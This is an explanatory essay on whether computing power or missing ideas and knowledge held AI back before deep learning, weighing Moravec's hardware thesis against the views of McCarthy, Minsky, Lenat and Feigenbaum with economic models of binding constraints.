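# Was computing power the binding constraint on AI before deep learning?

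## What it means for computing power to be the binding constraint

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the attempt to build machines that do things people need intelligence to do, such as using language, recognising objects or making plans. The field got its name with a summer workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956. For the next half-century, its researchers repeatedly promised more than their programs delivered. Then, from about 2012, deep learning (the training of many-layered neural networks on many examples) began to succeed at tasks where earlier approaches had stalled. Computers in 2012 were millions of times faster than those of 1956. Slow machines may therefore explain why the earlier work fell short, though people who have studied the period disagree about how much they explain.

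The disagreement predates the Dartmouth workshop. In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) granted that existing computers might be too slow and too small to simulate the higher functions of the brain. But they wrote that "the major obstacle is not lack of machine capacity" but that nobody knew how to write programs that made full use of the machines. They wrote this before anyone had seriously tried to write such programs, so it shows little more than what the founders believed.

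### Units, and how the programs work

Compute means the number of arithmetic operations that a program uses, or that a machine can supply in a given time. The usual unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as an addition or multiplication of numbers with a fractional part. FLOP/s is the number of these operations a machine performs per second. A job of 10¹⁵ FLOP takes a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days, on a machine that runs at 10⁹ FLOP/s. A machine a thousand times faster finishes it in about 17 minutes.

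The published figure for older computers is usually MIPS, millions of instructions per second, where an instruction may be an addition, a comparison or a transfer of data. MIPS figures are rough. Anders Sandberg and the economist Robin Hanson both commented on an essay by the roboticist Hans Moravec in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998). Sandberg objected that the number depends heavily on the benchmark and on the design of the machine. Moravec answered that the benchmarks he used usually agreed to within a factor of two. That is accurate enough for comparisons that span factors of thousands.

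*Compute trends across three eras of machine learning* (2022), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, describes two ways to estimate the compute used to train a system. One is to count the operations directly. The other is to multiply the hardware's speed by the running time and by the share of that speed the program actually used. The group often had to guess that share, commonly at 10%. Both estimates cover only the final training run, not failed attempts or trial runs.

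A neural network is in effect a long formula with adjustable numbers, called weights. Its units are arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the products, passes the sum through a simple curve and sends the result to the next layer. In a multilayer perceptron, the basic kind of network, every unit connects to every unit of the next layer. A convolutional network, designed for images, applies the same small filters at every position in the picture and so needs far fewer weights. Training usually starts from random weights. The program runs an example through the network and compares the output with the right answer. It then uses backpropagation, which works backwards from the error through the layers, to compute how each weight should change to reduce the error. It adjusts the weights slightly and moves on to the next example. In a multilayer perceptron this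 takes about six operations per weight per example, so training a network with 10,000 weights on 10,000 examples, a hundred times each, takes about 6 × 10¹⁰ FLOP. A computer running at 10⁹ FLOP/s would need a minute for this, and one running at 10⁶ FLOP/s would need about seventeen hours.

An expert system reasons from rules written by specialists, or by programmers who interviewed them, such as "if the patient has a fever and a stiff neck, suspect meningitis." A general-purpose part of the program looks for rules whose conditions match the known facts, adds their conclusions to the facts, and repeats until nothing new follows. It can also start from a question and work back to the facts needed to answer it. Running a few hundred rules takes little compute, but collecting them is slow and expensive, a problem researchers came to call the knowledge-acquisition bottleneck.

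A chess program searches by generating every legal move, every reply to each move, and so on down to some depth. It scores the final positions with a formula that gives points for things like having a queen or a safe king, then works back up, assuming that each side picks its best move. Programmers measure depth in plies, where a ply is one move by one player. A typical position has about 35 legal moves, so each extra ply multiplies the work by about 35, or by about 6 if the program is very good at skipping lines that cannot affect the choice. A machine ten times faster can therefore search, at best, a little more than one ply deeper in the same time.

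### From 1956 to 2012

Neural networks that learned from examples appeared in the late 1950s and fell out of favour around 1970. Programs that manipulated symbols by logical rules dominated the field through the 1960s and were still dominant when funding collapsed in the mid-1970s. Expert systems revived funding, with Japan launching its Fifth Generation project in 1982 and the US Defense Department its Strategic Computing programme in 1983. Backpropagation became widely known in 1986 and revived interest in neural networks, but in the 1990s many researchers moved on to support vector machines, classifiers that find the widest-margin boundary between classes by solving an optimization problem with a single best value. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997. In 2012 AlexNet, a convolutional network trained on GPUs (graphics chips that do many simple calculations at once), won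 an image-recognition contest by a wide margin.

*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) estimated the training compute of 19 milestone machine learning systems from 1952 to 2010 and found that it doubled about every 20 months, with a plausible range of 17 to 29. This is close to Moore's law, under which transistor density doubles roughly every two years. The trend rises from about 3 × 10⁴ FLOP to 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP. After 2010 the doubling time dropped to about six months. Epoch AI now estimates that training compute has grown 4.4 times a year since 2010, mostly because of higher spending. It lists AlexNet at 4.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, over two thousand times the end point of the pre-2010 trend.

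Until 2010, researchers seem to have gained computing power mostly because prices fell, and afterwards because they also spent more on it. This pattern fits the view that compute had been holding the field back equally as well as the view that nobody had a method worth the expense until then. Nineteen systems in 58 years is also a small sample, and it leaves out expert systems and hand-written chess programs because it includes only influential systems with a learning component.

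### Necessary, scarce and binding

Economists who study poor countries face a similar puzzle, because these countries usually have many problems at once. In *Growth Diagnostics*, Hausmann, Rodrik and Velasco (2005) assign each distortion in an economy a number λ, which is the direct gain in welfare from reducing that distortion slightly, ignoring any effects on other distortions. When a constraint stops binding, its λ is zero. They advise governments to target the distortion with the largest λ, and warn that it may not be the largest distortion. For example, a country may tax foreign borrowing heavily, but abolishing the tax will change almost nothing if firms there see little worth investing in.

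For AI, the binding constraint is the shortage that, if relieved with everything else unchanged, would have improved the result most. Nobody disputes that compute was necessary, but calling it the binding constraint is a stronger claim. Włodzisław Duch, another of the commentators who joined Hanson, called speed "just one necessary condition". An enormous shortfall would not establish the stronger claim either. Moravec put the gap between AI's computers and the human brain at a hundred million-fold, but even if he was right, we may not be able to tell from the gap's size how much closing it would achieve, as with the tax on borrowing.

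A necessary input is easy to mistake for a binding constraint. *Finance as the Binding Constraint to Growth*, by Cheston, Cunningham and colleagues, draws on more than a decade of growth diagnoses and reports that a shortage of finance, which all production needs, is often hard to rule out as the binding constraint. Computing power presents the same difficulty, because every AI program uses some and a great many would do at least slightly better with more.

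### A toy model

Sevilla and colleagues name compute, data and algorithms as the fundamental factors behind progress in machine learning. Measure each against what a task needs, so that 1 means "enough", and let performance equal the smallest of them:

performance = min(compute ÷ compute needed, data ÷ data needed, method ÷ method needed)

Complements are inputs that each raise the value of the others, so adding more of only one soon stops helping. The inputs in this formula are the most extreme kind, where it stops helping at once. Suppose that recognising objects in photographs takes 10¹⁵ FLOP, a million labelled pictures and a method of quality 1. Quality has no natural unit, so that last number is only illustrative. A laboratory has 10¹⁴ FLOP, 20,000 pictures and a method of quality 0.5.

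| What the laboratory gets | Compute | Data | Method | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.5 | 0.02 |
| Ten times the compute | 1 | 0.02 | 0.5 | 0.02 |
| Ten times the data | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Ten times both | 1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

The faster machine doesn't improve performance, even though the laboratory started with a tenth of the compute it needed. Ten times the data raises performance fivefold. Compute is then the smallest term, so more pictures don't help. The binding constraint can therefore change within a few years and differ between two tasks in the same year, so the question of whether it was compute may not have one answer for the whole period.

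The model's weakest point is its separate term for method, because better methods often work by needing less compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) measures this with the compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which a better method reduces the compute needed for the same performance. With a gain of ten, the laboratory could use its 10¹⁴ FLOP to reach the performance that previously required 10¹⁵, as if it had bought the faster machine.

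Some methods are scale-dependent improvements, meaning that their compute-equivalent gain grows with the amount of compute used. Gundlach and colleagues compared two network designs for text, the older LSTM and the transformer. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times as much to reach a more demanding one. They estimate that the factor was about 77 at 2017 compute levels. Their fitted curves begin at 10¹⁶ FLOP, well above the whole pre-2010 trend, so these figures do not apply to the 1980s, but the advantage of some methods might have grown with compute then too. A researcher with a slow machine could have tried a good method, seen no advantage and dropped it, and it would then be hard to say whether the field had lacked the idea or the compute.

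### When inputs can stand in for one another

Real inputs are rarely so rigid. A programmer short of pictures can train for longer on shifted and distorted copies of the ones available, which trades compute for data. Economists cover the whole range of cases with one formula, which Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, apply to AI research. For compute K and data D with equal weight it reads:

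performance = (½Kʳ + ½Dʳ)^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1)/σ

The number σ measures how easily one input replaces the other. Near zero the formula reduces to the minimum of the two. At 1 it becomes the square root of K × D, and above 1 the inputs count as substitutes. Here is what happens to the same laboratory, with compute at 0.1 and data at 0.02:

| σ | Tenfold compute multiplies performance by | Tenfold data multiplies performance by |
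|---|---|---|
| near 0 | 1 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.2 | 4 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| 2 | 6.2 | 2.8 |

The shortages are the same in every row, but data is the binding constraint at the top of the table and compute is at the bottom. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that whether an input becomes a bottleneck depends on how complementary the inputs are. It expresses an input's influence as an elasticity, the percentage by which output rises when that input rises by one per cent and the others stay fixed.

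Measuring σ is hard even with recent records. Whitfill and Wu used 27 yearly observations of four AI companies between 2014 and 2024 to estimate how well research compute can replace researchers. When they counted compute in raw operations, they estimated σ at 2.58, which makes the two substitutes. When they counted it as the number of experiments a company could run near the size of its largest models, they estimated σ at −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero and makes the two close to perfect complements. Since the estimate depends this much on how compute is counted, even for companies whose spending is partly on record, a formula will not settle the question for the 1970s.

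### What people mean when they blame the hardware

"AI lacked computing power" can mean several things, and it is possible to accept one of them and reject the rest.

The strongest version of the claim that computing power was the binding constraint is that the methods already known needed only more of it. If that is true, a researcher in 1986 with a multilayer perceptron and the hardware of 2012 should have been able to get results close to those of 2012.

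A different claim, about discovery, is that more compute would soon have produced the missing methods, because people who can finish an experiment in an hour instead of a month try more ideas. Hanson asked Moravec why, if compute determines the rate of progress, not give supercomputers to a few researchers and fire everybody else. Moravec supposed that a thousand researchers have 100-MIPS machines, that the price of computing halves every year, and that human-level AI requires 10⁸ MIPS. Their machines would then be fast enough in year 20. With only ten researchers, each with a supercomputer, the date would move to year 14. But Moravec doubted that ten people could do enough trial and error in that time. Many contributions depend on luck, and luck depends on the number of attempts, so researchers complement compute. Hanson replied that the argument still needed a production function, a rule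 giving the rate of successful trials for a given number of people and machines.

The most modest claim is that compute was scarce, but so perhaps were labelled data, software and practical know-how, and that more of any one of them would have done little without more of the others.

### Whose computer?

The fastest computer in the world, the fastest one AI researchers could use, and the one on a typical researcher's desk were very different machines. Moravec's claim that the computers used for AI stayed at about 1 MIPS from 1960 to 1990 concerns the typical machine, and Hanson objected that Moravec gave no figures for the best one available. Moravec replied that nearly all supercomputers were in nuclear weapons laboratories or at the National Security Agency, the US codebreaking service, and that the few millions spent on AI over decades would not have bought a serious one. Chess programmers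 got time on such machines only while the makers were testing them before delivery.

A computer's advertised speed can also overstate the computing power a program gets from it. In 1992 Moravec tried half a dozen ways of fitting a robot-mapping program onto a Connection Machine with 4,096 processors. Communication delays between the processors kept the program to about 40 MIPS, while the workstation on his desk ran at 20 MIPS. This is Moravec's recollection of a single program, though he adds that other users had the same experience.

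### Four kinds of test

Researchers can test whether computing power was the binding constraint by running an old method on modern hardware. If a network design from the 1980s does well, that supports the claim that known methods needed only more compute, and if it does poorly, something else was missing. But researchers who rerun old methods usually also have modern data and know which settings work, so a good result may not be due to compute alone.

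The reverse test is to run a new method with old compute. If a later method would have fitted on a 1995 machine, the field in 1995 lacked the idea. The test is weaker evidence about whether researchers then had enough compute to discover the method, because finding a method can take many more runs than using it once, and published training totals omit those extra runs.

A government programme or a single laboratory sometimes obtained far more compute than its contemporaries had. If compute was the binding constraint, these projects should have pulled ahead, provided that their programs could use the speed.

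In a few fields, researchers can plot performance against compute. On logarithmic axes, the slope is the elasticity that Cunningham and colleagues define, and a steeper slope suggests that compute mattered more. The cleanest plots keep the program fixed and change only the machine, because programs also improved over the years. Hanson saw a harder problem in the choice of fields. Moravec's examples of progress in step with machine speed were chess, image analysis, and speech and handwriting recognition, which many AI researchers had long avoided because they expected processor speed to be the limit there. They chose problems where they expected knowledge to be the limit, so a steep slope for chess is weak evidence about those problems.

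## The view that computing power set the pace

Hans Moravec has argued for longer than almost anyone that slow machines held AI back. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalls reaching this view in the early 1970s as a student of John McCarthy, who thought existing computers were fast enough. Moravec was working on robot vision, and the laboratory's PDP-10 mainframe was far too slow to process stereo pictures as they came in.

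Moravec (1976), in *The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence*, blamed a shortage of computing power for the field's disappointing results. Octopuses, birds and mammals developed clever behaviour along largely separate evolutionary lines, so he thought intelligence might be easier to build than people assumed, given enough processing power. He estimated that the human visual system applies about 10,000 simple operations, such as finding edges, to a million-point image every second. A PDP-10 needed 160 seconds for one such operation, making it 1.6 million times slower. That figure applied to a finely tuned program with the computer to itself. He reckoned that sharing the machine with other users and programming in a convenient language could leave a researcher with a thousandth of its power.

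Moravec wrote that brute-force solutions to most AI problems were already known but too slow to run, so researchers spent their time looking for methods that needed less computation and might not exist. He argued that faster machines would also let them test rival schemes against each other and improve the better ones. He compared this to aviation, where engineers learned most about lift and turbulence after they had flown some bad aeroplanes: "With enough power anything will fly." The essay therefore claims both that known methods needed only more compute and that, with more compute, researchers would soon have found the missing ones. The first claim is hard to check because the passage names none of the brute-force solutions.

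### From the retina to the brain

Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, based a new estimate on the retina, the sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. It detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions for one such detection. Matching the retina therefore takes

100 instructions × 1,000,000 detections × 10 per second = 10⁹ instructions per second = 1,000 MIPS.

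The brain has about 100,000 times the volume of the retina, so matching the whole brain takes

1,000 MIPS × 100,000 = 10⁸ MIPS, or 100 million MIPS.

Moravec thought the chess machine Deep Blue supported his estimate of the brain's computing power. Deep Blue had about a thirtieth of that power, and he thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brain to chess. He had no separate evidence for that fraction.

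The step from retina to brain is the weakest. Anders Sandberg, commenting on the paper, compared neuron counts instead of volumes and found that the brain has only 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina, which implies 1 to 10 million MIPS. He also counted the signals passing between groups of cells in the cortex and arrived at 10 billion MIPS. Moravec preferred volume because evolution can as easily build one large neuron as two small ones. These estimates differ by a factor of up to 10,000, but even the lowest is a million times the 1 MIPS that Moravec thought AI programs had before 1990.

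Moravec's own estimate also changed. In 1976 he expected that within ten years a million dollars would buy enough computing power to match a human. By his account, the requirement rose from 10¹² operations per second in the 1970s to 10¹³ in the 1980s and 10¹⁴ in the 1990s, and he came to expect a personal computer of that power by about 2030. While the threshold kept rising, one could always explain a disappointing result by saying that the machines were still too slow.

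Better evidence comes from what robots could do at each computing speed. According to Moravec, vision programs could follow a white line at 1 MIPS, complex grey patches at 10 and roads at 100. He thought 1,000 MIPS would be enough for a coarse three-dimensional sense of the surroundings, and 10,000 for finding objects in a cluttered scene. Programs could already find such objects in about an hour at 10 MIPS, so at 10,000 MIPS they would need about four seconds. This is the kind of case that would support the strongest claim, because the method already worked but was slow. The tasks at lower speeds are weaker evidence, because the programs changed along with the machines.

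### Thirty years at 1 MIPS

Moravec argued that fast-growing computing power did not produce steady progress in AI after 1960 because AI researchers did not get the faster hardware. He wrote that general computer power grew a hundred thousandfold between 1960 and 1990, while the power available to AI programs stayed near 1 MIPS, a stagnation he called the big freeze.

| Period | Typical AI computer | Price | Speed |
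|---|---|---|---|
| Late 1950s | IBM 704 | As much as a 1998 supercomputer | A good fraction of 1 MIPS |
| 1960s | PDP-1, PDP-6 | A few million dollars | A good fraction of 1 MIPS |
| 1970s | PDP-10 | About a million dollars | Just under 1 MIPS |
| Early 1980s | Vax | $100,000 | 1 MIPS |
| Mid-1980s | Sun-3 workstation | $10,000 | About 1 MIPS |
| 1990 | Low-end personal computer | $1,000 | 1 MIPS |

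Money explains most of this. The first reasoning and translation programs disappointed their backers, and after 1957 the US government kept up moderate support mainly for fear of another surprise like the Sputnik satellite. Military funding fell sharply around the end of the Vietnam war, and laboratories kept using ageing machines. Budgets recovered somewhat in the early 1980s, but more groups shared them. As computer prices fell, researchers got more machines, which shortened queues but did not make programs run faster. Moravec also blamed habit and a lingering belief that the early machines should have been powerful enough. In 1976 he had said that people kept quiet about the shortage because admitting it might make AI look impractical and lose them their grants.

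The hundred-thousandfold figure overstates what a laboratory could have bought. It matches Moravec's rates of improvement: doubling every two years from 1960 to 1980 gives a factor of about 1,000, and doubling every 18 months in the 1980s gives another factor of 100. But Moravec also put the supercomputers of 1990 at a billion calculations per second, or roughly 1,000 MIPS. Moving from a typical AI computer to one of those would have increased computing power about a thousandfold.

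The trend estimated by Sevilla and colleagues implies that a milestone learning system used under a million operations in 1960 and around 10¹¹ in 1990. At 1 MIPS, with one instruction per operation, the first would take less than a second and the second about a day. Researchers whose machines stayed at that speed could therefore keep using more compute by letting their programs run longer, and for much of the period the best-known learning systems used far less compute than a researcher willing to wait could have used. A robot has to respond while it is moving, so it can't take longer to compute, which may be why a roboticist felt the shortage so early. These run times are rough, because the trend is based on few systems and old computers often needed several instructions per operation.

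According to Moravec, the computing power available to individual AI programs roughly doubled every year after 1990, reaching 30 MIPS by 1994 and 500 by 1998. Machines began to read print, recognise speech and translate, and robots drove across country. In 1996 a theorem-proving program called EQP found a proof that mathematicians had sought for sixty years, after running for five weeks on a 50-MIPS computer. At 1 MIPS the same run would have taken nearly five years.

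More power also changed which methods were worth using. At 10 MIPS, programs that read printed text relied on hand-built detectors for parts of letters, whereas at 100 MIPS they could learn unusual typefaces from examples. But learning programs needed data as well as speed. The speech recogniser Sphinx II, which Moravec cites as a success of 1992, learned from hundreds of hours of recordings of thousands of volunteers. Its makers had both more data and more compute, so the improvement does not show how much the faster machines would have achieved alone.

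### Researchers or machines

Moravec argued that the typical researcher's computer set the pace of AI, with chess and a few other fields as exceptions. Hanson asked him about firing most researchers and buying supercomputers for the rest. Moravec replied that handing the equipment of 99% of AI sites to the remaining 1% would have given those researchers a hundred times the power, worth about seven years of progress, but he guessed that the political fallout would have cut funding by 90%. Hanson answered that by Moravec's own logic this would still have been an improvement, since a tenth of the money shared among a hundredth of the researchers leaves each with ten times as much. Moravec then conceded that other bottlenecks would appear if somebody gave a few researchers 100 trillion operations per second overnight, but he maintained that computing power set the pace under the conditions of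 the time.

Moravec's model of a thousand researchers against ten assumes that a researcher costs $100,000 a year, and so does a 100-MIPS workstation with its support. Going from 100 MIPS to the required 10⁸ is a millionfold increase, or about twenty yearly doublings. If each remaining researcher gets m times the standard machine, the date is roughly

year = 20 − log₂ m.

The table gives Moravec's four scenarios. Its last column multiplies the number of researchers by the number of years.

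| Researchers | Computing power each (m) | Year of human-level AI | Person-years of research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 20 | 20,000 |
| 500 | 2 | 19 | 9,500 |
| 125 | 8 | 17 | 2,125 |
| 10 | 100 | 14 | 140 |

Total spending on machines is the same in every row. The ten remaining researchers would have 140 person-years to make all the necessary discoveries, while the full thousand would have 20,000. The model leaves out how many discoveries AI needs and how quickly people make them, which is why Hanson wanted a production function. He added that if extra workers never got in one another's way, the best plan would be to stop research immediately and hire millions of people when the hardware became cheap enough.

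Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, offer a function of this kind:

research output = A × K^0.2 × L^0.8

K is the stock of computing power, L is the number of researchers and A is a constant for productivity. The exponents come from the share of income that American research organisations spend on pay, about 80%, rather than from a fit to the history of AI. If Moravec's funders keep K the same and cut L from 1,000 to 10, annual output falls to (1/100)^0.8, or about 2.5%, of its former level. By this formula, Moravec was right to keep the 1,000 researchers.

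The same formula attributes most of the progress over time to hardware. Computing power that doubles every two years grows 32-fold in a decade, and 32^0.2 is 2, so research output doubles every ten years even if the number of researchers stays the same. Douglas and Verstyuk found that AI papers and patents grew at about that rate. Yet 1% more researchers would have raised output four times as much as 1% more computing power. An input can account for most of the progress because it grew fastest, even if it was not the binding constraint.

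However, papers and patents measure activity better than ability. Douglas and Verstyuk's index of performance on machine learning tests doubled every two and a half to three years, much faster than the formula predicts, and they suspect that AI's share of the world's computing had been rising. They assume a constant share, which conflicts with Moravec's freeze. The formula also sets σ, which measures how easily one input can replace the other, at 1. Of Whitfill and Wu's two estimates of σ for recent AI companies, one is above 1 and the other is below.

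Moravec answered Hanson's objection about fields short of knowledge by saying that the founders of AI had tried to copy only the conscious surface of thought. The unconscious remainder, he said, required trillions of operations per second "as well as Terabytes of accumulated knowledge." When Hanson asked whether faster hardware would supply those terabytes, Moravec said that bigger systems would need far more experimentation and data gathering than anyone had attempted. By then he was mainly defending the claim about discovery, while accepting that AI also needed a great deal of data.

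### Methods that waited for cheaper computers

Jürgen Schmidhuber, whose research group developed the LSTM, comes closer to the claim that known methods needed only more compute. His *Annotated History of Modern AI and Deep Learning* (2022) dates the publication of backpropagation to 1970 and the first deep convolutional network to 1979. He traces much of the rest to his group's work in 1990 and 1991, which included training a network first on unlabelled data and a close relative of the transformer. His student Sepp Hochreiter also worked out that deep networks failed to learn because the error signal shrinks or explodes as it passes back through many layers. The LSTM grew out of that analysis. Schmidhuber writes that computers at the time were about a million times slower per dollar than in 2022.

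Schmidhuber's clearest example is translation. In 2001 his group showed that an LSTM could learn simple formal languages that the standard statistical models could not. He writes that computing still had to become 1,000 times cheaper before Google Translate switched to LSTMs in 2016. But by his own rule, computing gets ten times cheaper every five years, and so 1,000 times cheaper in fifteen. His figure therefore measures how much prices fell over those years. The translation system might have needed a smaller drop, or something else as well.

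Schmidhuber's chronology also includes many inventions made after 1991. The version of the LSTM that became standard dates from 1999–2000. A method for training it to match speech to text without marking where each sound begins followed in 2006, and in 2015 his students built the first working feedforward network with hundreds of layers. He acknowledges that running the old mathematics on modern hardware took a great deal of software engineering, and that he has an apparent conflict of interest because the history gives his own team a prominent place. Slow hardware may well have delayed these methods for years, but the ones that succeeded also included changes made after 1991.

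The evidence that computing power set the pace is firmer for the last few years before deep learning took off. *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning (2020)* describes deep networks in 2009 as still too slow for large applications, so researchers built smaller ones or trained them on fewer examples. Moving the work to GPUs made it 5 to 15 times faster at first and more than 35 times faster by 2012. Researchers who train on fewer examples than they have are short of computing power rather than data, at least on that task.

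### The bitter lesson and a reply

In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Richard Sutton, known for his work on reinforcement learning (training by reward), argues from seventy years of AI research that general methods that can use more computing power overtake programs built on human knowledge. Researchers usually plan as if their computing power will stay fixed, he says. Under that constraint, building in human knowledge is one of the few ways to improve a program, and it helps immediately. But much more computing power soon becomes available, and the program gains little from it. Sutton names search and learning as the two methods that seem to scale without limit as computing power grows.

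Sutton writes that in chess, deep search beat programs that relied on human understanding of the game. Go followed about twenty years later, with search and learning from self-play. Statistical methods won in speech recognition from the 1970s onwards, and neural networks later displaced hand-designed features in computer vision. His argument is a narrower form of the claim that known methods needed only more compute, since it covers search and learning but not the rule-based programs that occupied much of the field. It also explains why sensible researchers with slow machines chose methods that were later displaced. However, Sutton picked his cases knowing how they ended, and he gives no compute figures for them. He also leaves out programs that used search or learning on a large scale and failed.

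*The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power (2022)* measures how much computing power contributed to progress in chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding and oil exploration, and credits it with half or more of the improvement in all five. But that share implicitly includes the changes in algorithms that programmers needed to use the added power, so it does not isolate the effect of faster machines.

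The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton's essay within about a week. His reply, *A Better Lesson*, points out that people designed convolutional networks to recognize an object wherever it appears in a picture. He estimates that a network would need many orders of magnitude more compute to learn this from examples. People also choose the network's layout and training procedure and label the pictures. Brooks concludes that human ingenuity has moved to other parts of the work and that a fair comparison should count all of it. In economic terms, he holds that compute and human design are complements.

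Sutton accepts convolution in his essay, so he and Brooks disagree partly about what counts as building in knowledge. The success of convolutional networks supports Sutton if they are a general method, but if they build in human understanding of images, researchers needed that idea as well as faster machines. Brooks estimates that matching the idea's benefit would have taken an enormous amount of hardware.

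Samuel Albanie, a former computer vision researcher who now works on AI evaluation, revived Moravec's thesis in *Reflections on 2025*, a letter dated 30 December 2025. He calls it the Compute Theory of Everything (Albanie, 2025). He retells the story of the freeze, reads Sutton's essay as stating the same principle, and expects the much larger computers now on order to bring further gains. Like Moravec in 1976, he holds that researchers should have put computing power ahead of clever design. New Savanna's *The compute theory of everything* (2026), a blog post about the letter, objects that compute is necessary but not sufficient, because today's language models have a limited design.

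Albanie's personal evidence is that in early 2021 a simple system trained with far more compute overtook the specialised network designs he had spent months on. By then, almost a decade after AlexNet, researchers had networks that reliably improved with scale. Researchers in 1976 would have needed a method that improved with scale in the same way before a faster computer could bring them similar gains.

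## The view that ideas and knowledge were missing

John McCarthy, Moravec's adviser, thought the main problem was missing methods. In *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec*, McCarthy (1976) doubted that the ideas AI researchers then had would produce human-level intelligence, or even human-level vision, on machines a billion times faster, which was a thousand times more than Moravec considered necessary. McCarthy also believed that existing computers could reach human-level intelligence, and perhaps human-level vision, if people programmed them well enough. Moravec recalls McCarthy joking that the necessary breakthroughs would take two Newtons and three Einsteins.

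McCarthy conceded that the shortest path to AI might well include the million-fold increase in speed that Moravec wanted. The two positions are compatible because the right program might have run on a 1976 computer, and people might still have found it sooner with faster ones.

McCarthy rejected Moravec's claim that researchers already knew brute-force solutions to most AI problems, calling it "simply false". Anyone who has a slow method can demonstrate it by waiting. By McCarthy's reading of Moravec's estimates, a PDP-10 would need 160,000 seconds, a little under two days, to process one picture fully, and the newer KL-10 would need about nine hours. Moravec had already used several times that much computer time, so he should have been able to show a brute-force solution to vision if he had one. The figures in Moravec's essay imply about eighteen days per picture on the PDP-10, but even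 that is short enough to do once. Moravec could have defended the claim that speed helps people find methods by replying that nobody gets such a program right the first time, and that eighteen-day runs allow about twenty attempts a year. But he would then have had to give up the claim that researchers already had the methods.

Three decades later, McCarthy (2007), in *What is Artificial Intelligence?*, still thought that the computers of thirty years earlier had been fast enough "if only we knew how to program them". He argued that when a program needs a great deal of computation to match people, its designers don't understand how to do the task efficiently. He thought Go programs played badly because they could not divide a position into parts, analyse each part and then consider how the parts interact. Programs later beat the best players through search and learning, without anyone writing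 that procedure into them. This counts against his explanation, although those programs also relied on learning methods that nobody had in 1976.

His general claim is hard to test. Until somebody writes a human-level program for a 1976 computer, one can blame every failure on the programmers, just as Moravec could always blame the machines. People have run later methods on old hardware, including a small transformer on a PDP-11, a 1970s minicomputer, but these programs are far from human-level intelligence.

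Marvin Minsky, who signed the Dartmouth proposal with McCarthy, was blunter. For *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research*, Olazaran (1991) asked him about the complaint that the US Defense Department's research agency, ARPA, had refused to fund neural networks in the early 1960s. Minsky replied that he did not know what the researchers would have done with the money, and said, "The problem is that there were no good ideas." His own laboratory was looking for general principles and for ways to give programs more knowledge. In its *Proposal to ARPA for Research on Artificial Intelligence at M.I.T., 1970–1971*, the M.I.T. Artificial Intelligence Project planned to develop "packaged collections of knowledge" about many kinds of things and to make large programs easier to write and debug.

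### The knowledge principle

In *On the Thresholds of Knowledge* (1987), Douglas Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum, two leading builders of knowledge-based programs, turned this interest in knowledge into a general claim they called the knowledge principle. It holds that a program performs a complex task well mainly because of the specific things it knows about that task, such as facts, methods and rules of thumb. McCarthy thought AI needed theoretical breakthroughs, but Lenat and Feigenbaum thought researchers already understood reasoning well enough and had not given programs enough knowledge to reason with.

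Their main example is Dendral, a Stanford program that worked out the structure of molecules from laboratory measurements. The table shows how many structures Dendral considered for one formula, C₂₀H₄₃N, as its builders added knowledge.

| Knowledge added | Structures left | Reduced by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| Limits of three-dimensional space | 42,867,912 | – |
| How many bonds each atom can form | 14,715,814 | 2.9 |
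| Rules of thumb for mass spectrometer readings | 1,284,792 | 11 |
| First principles of chemistry | 1,074,648 | 1.2 |
| Rules for nuclear magnetic resonance readings | 1 | 1.1 million |

Lenat and Feigenbaum say that 43 million processors could also speed up a blind search 43 million times, perhaps by 1995. In 1965, researchers could already ask chemists what they knew.

The processors would have listed the 43 million structures sooner, but somebody would still have had to pick out the right one. Most of the reduction comes from the last row, which adds both a measurement of the sample and rules for reading it. Dendral is therefore good evidence that speed could not replace knowledge and data in this kind of chemistry, though other tasks may differ.

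Lenat and Feigenbaum also argue that speed helps less as problems get harder. With 35 options at each step, as in chess, looking four steps ahead means examining about 1.5 million possibilities, and a computer a thousand times faster can look only about two steps further. But if the program knows enough to ignore all but six options at each step, the original computer can look eight steps ahead, since 6⁸ is about 1.7 million. In their words, knowledge "may chip at the exponent", while faster or parallel machines only divide the time by a constant. They allow that a large enough increase in speed could be sufficient for tasks with a fixed target, such as beating every human at chess or understanding speech in real time.

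Lenat and Feigenbaum's most direct evidence about computing power comes from Eurisko, Lenat's program for discovering new concepts and rules of thumb. It ran for several thousand hours of processor time in half a dozen fields. They had expected processor time to be the limit, but concluded that Eurisko had too little everyday knowledge to build on. They argued that a program that starts with little knowledge will not learn much quickly. This is the builders' own judgement, and they describe no comparison run with far more processor time or far more knowledge. Lenat also had a stake in the conclusion, because he was by then leading Cyc, a project to write down everyday knowledge by hand. He and Feigenbaum thought that under a million entries would make a significant difference, and that the work would take about $50 million and 200 person-years over a decade. Twenty years later, McCarthy described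 Cyc's collection of common-sense facts as large but spotty.

Lenat and Feigenbaum listed "If only our neural net were big enough" among their colleagues' vain hopes. Today's language models start from random weights and learn much everyday knowledge from text, using enormous amounts of compute. Lenat and Feigenbaum were right that programs needed this knowledge, but people did not have to encode it by hand first. Once a program can learn from text, more compute and data can give it more knowledge, so the apparent shortage of knowledge in 1987 may have been partly due to limited compute.

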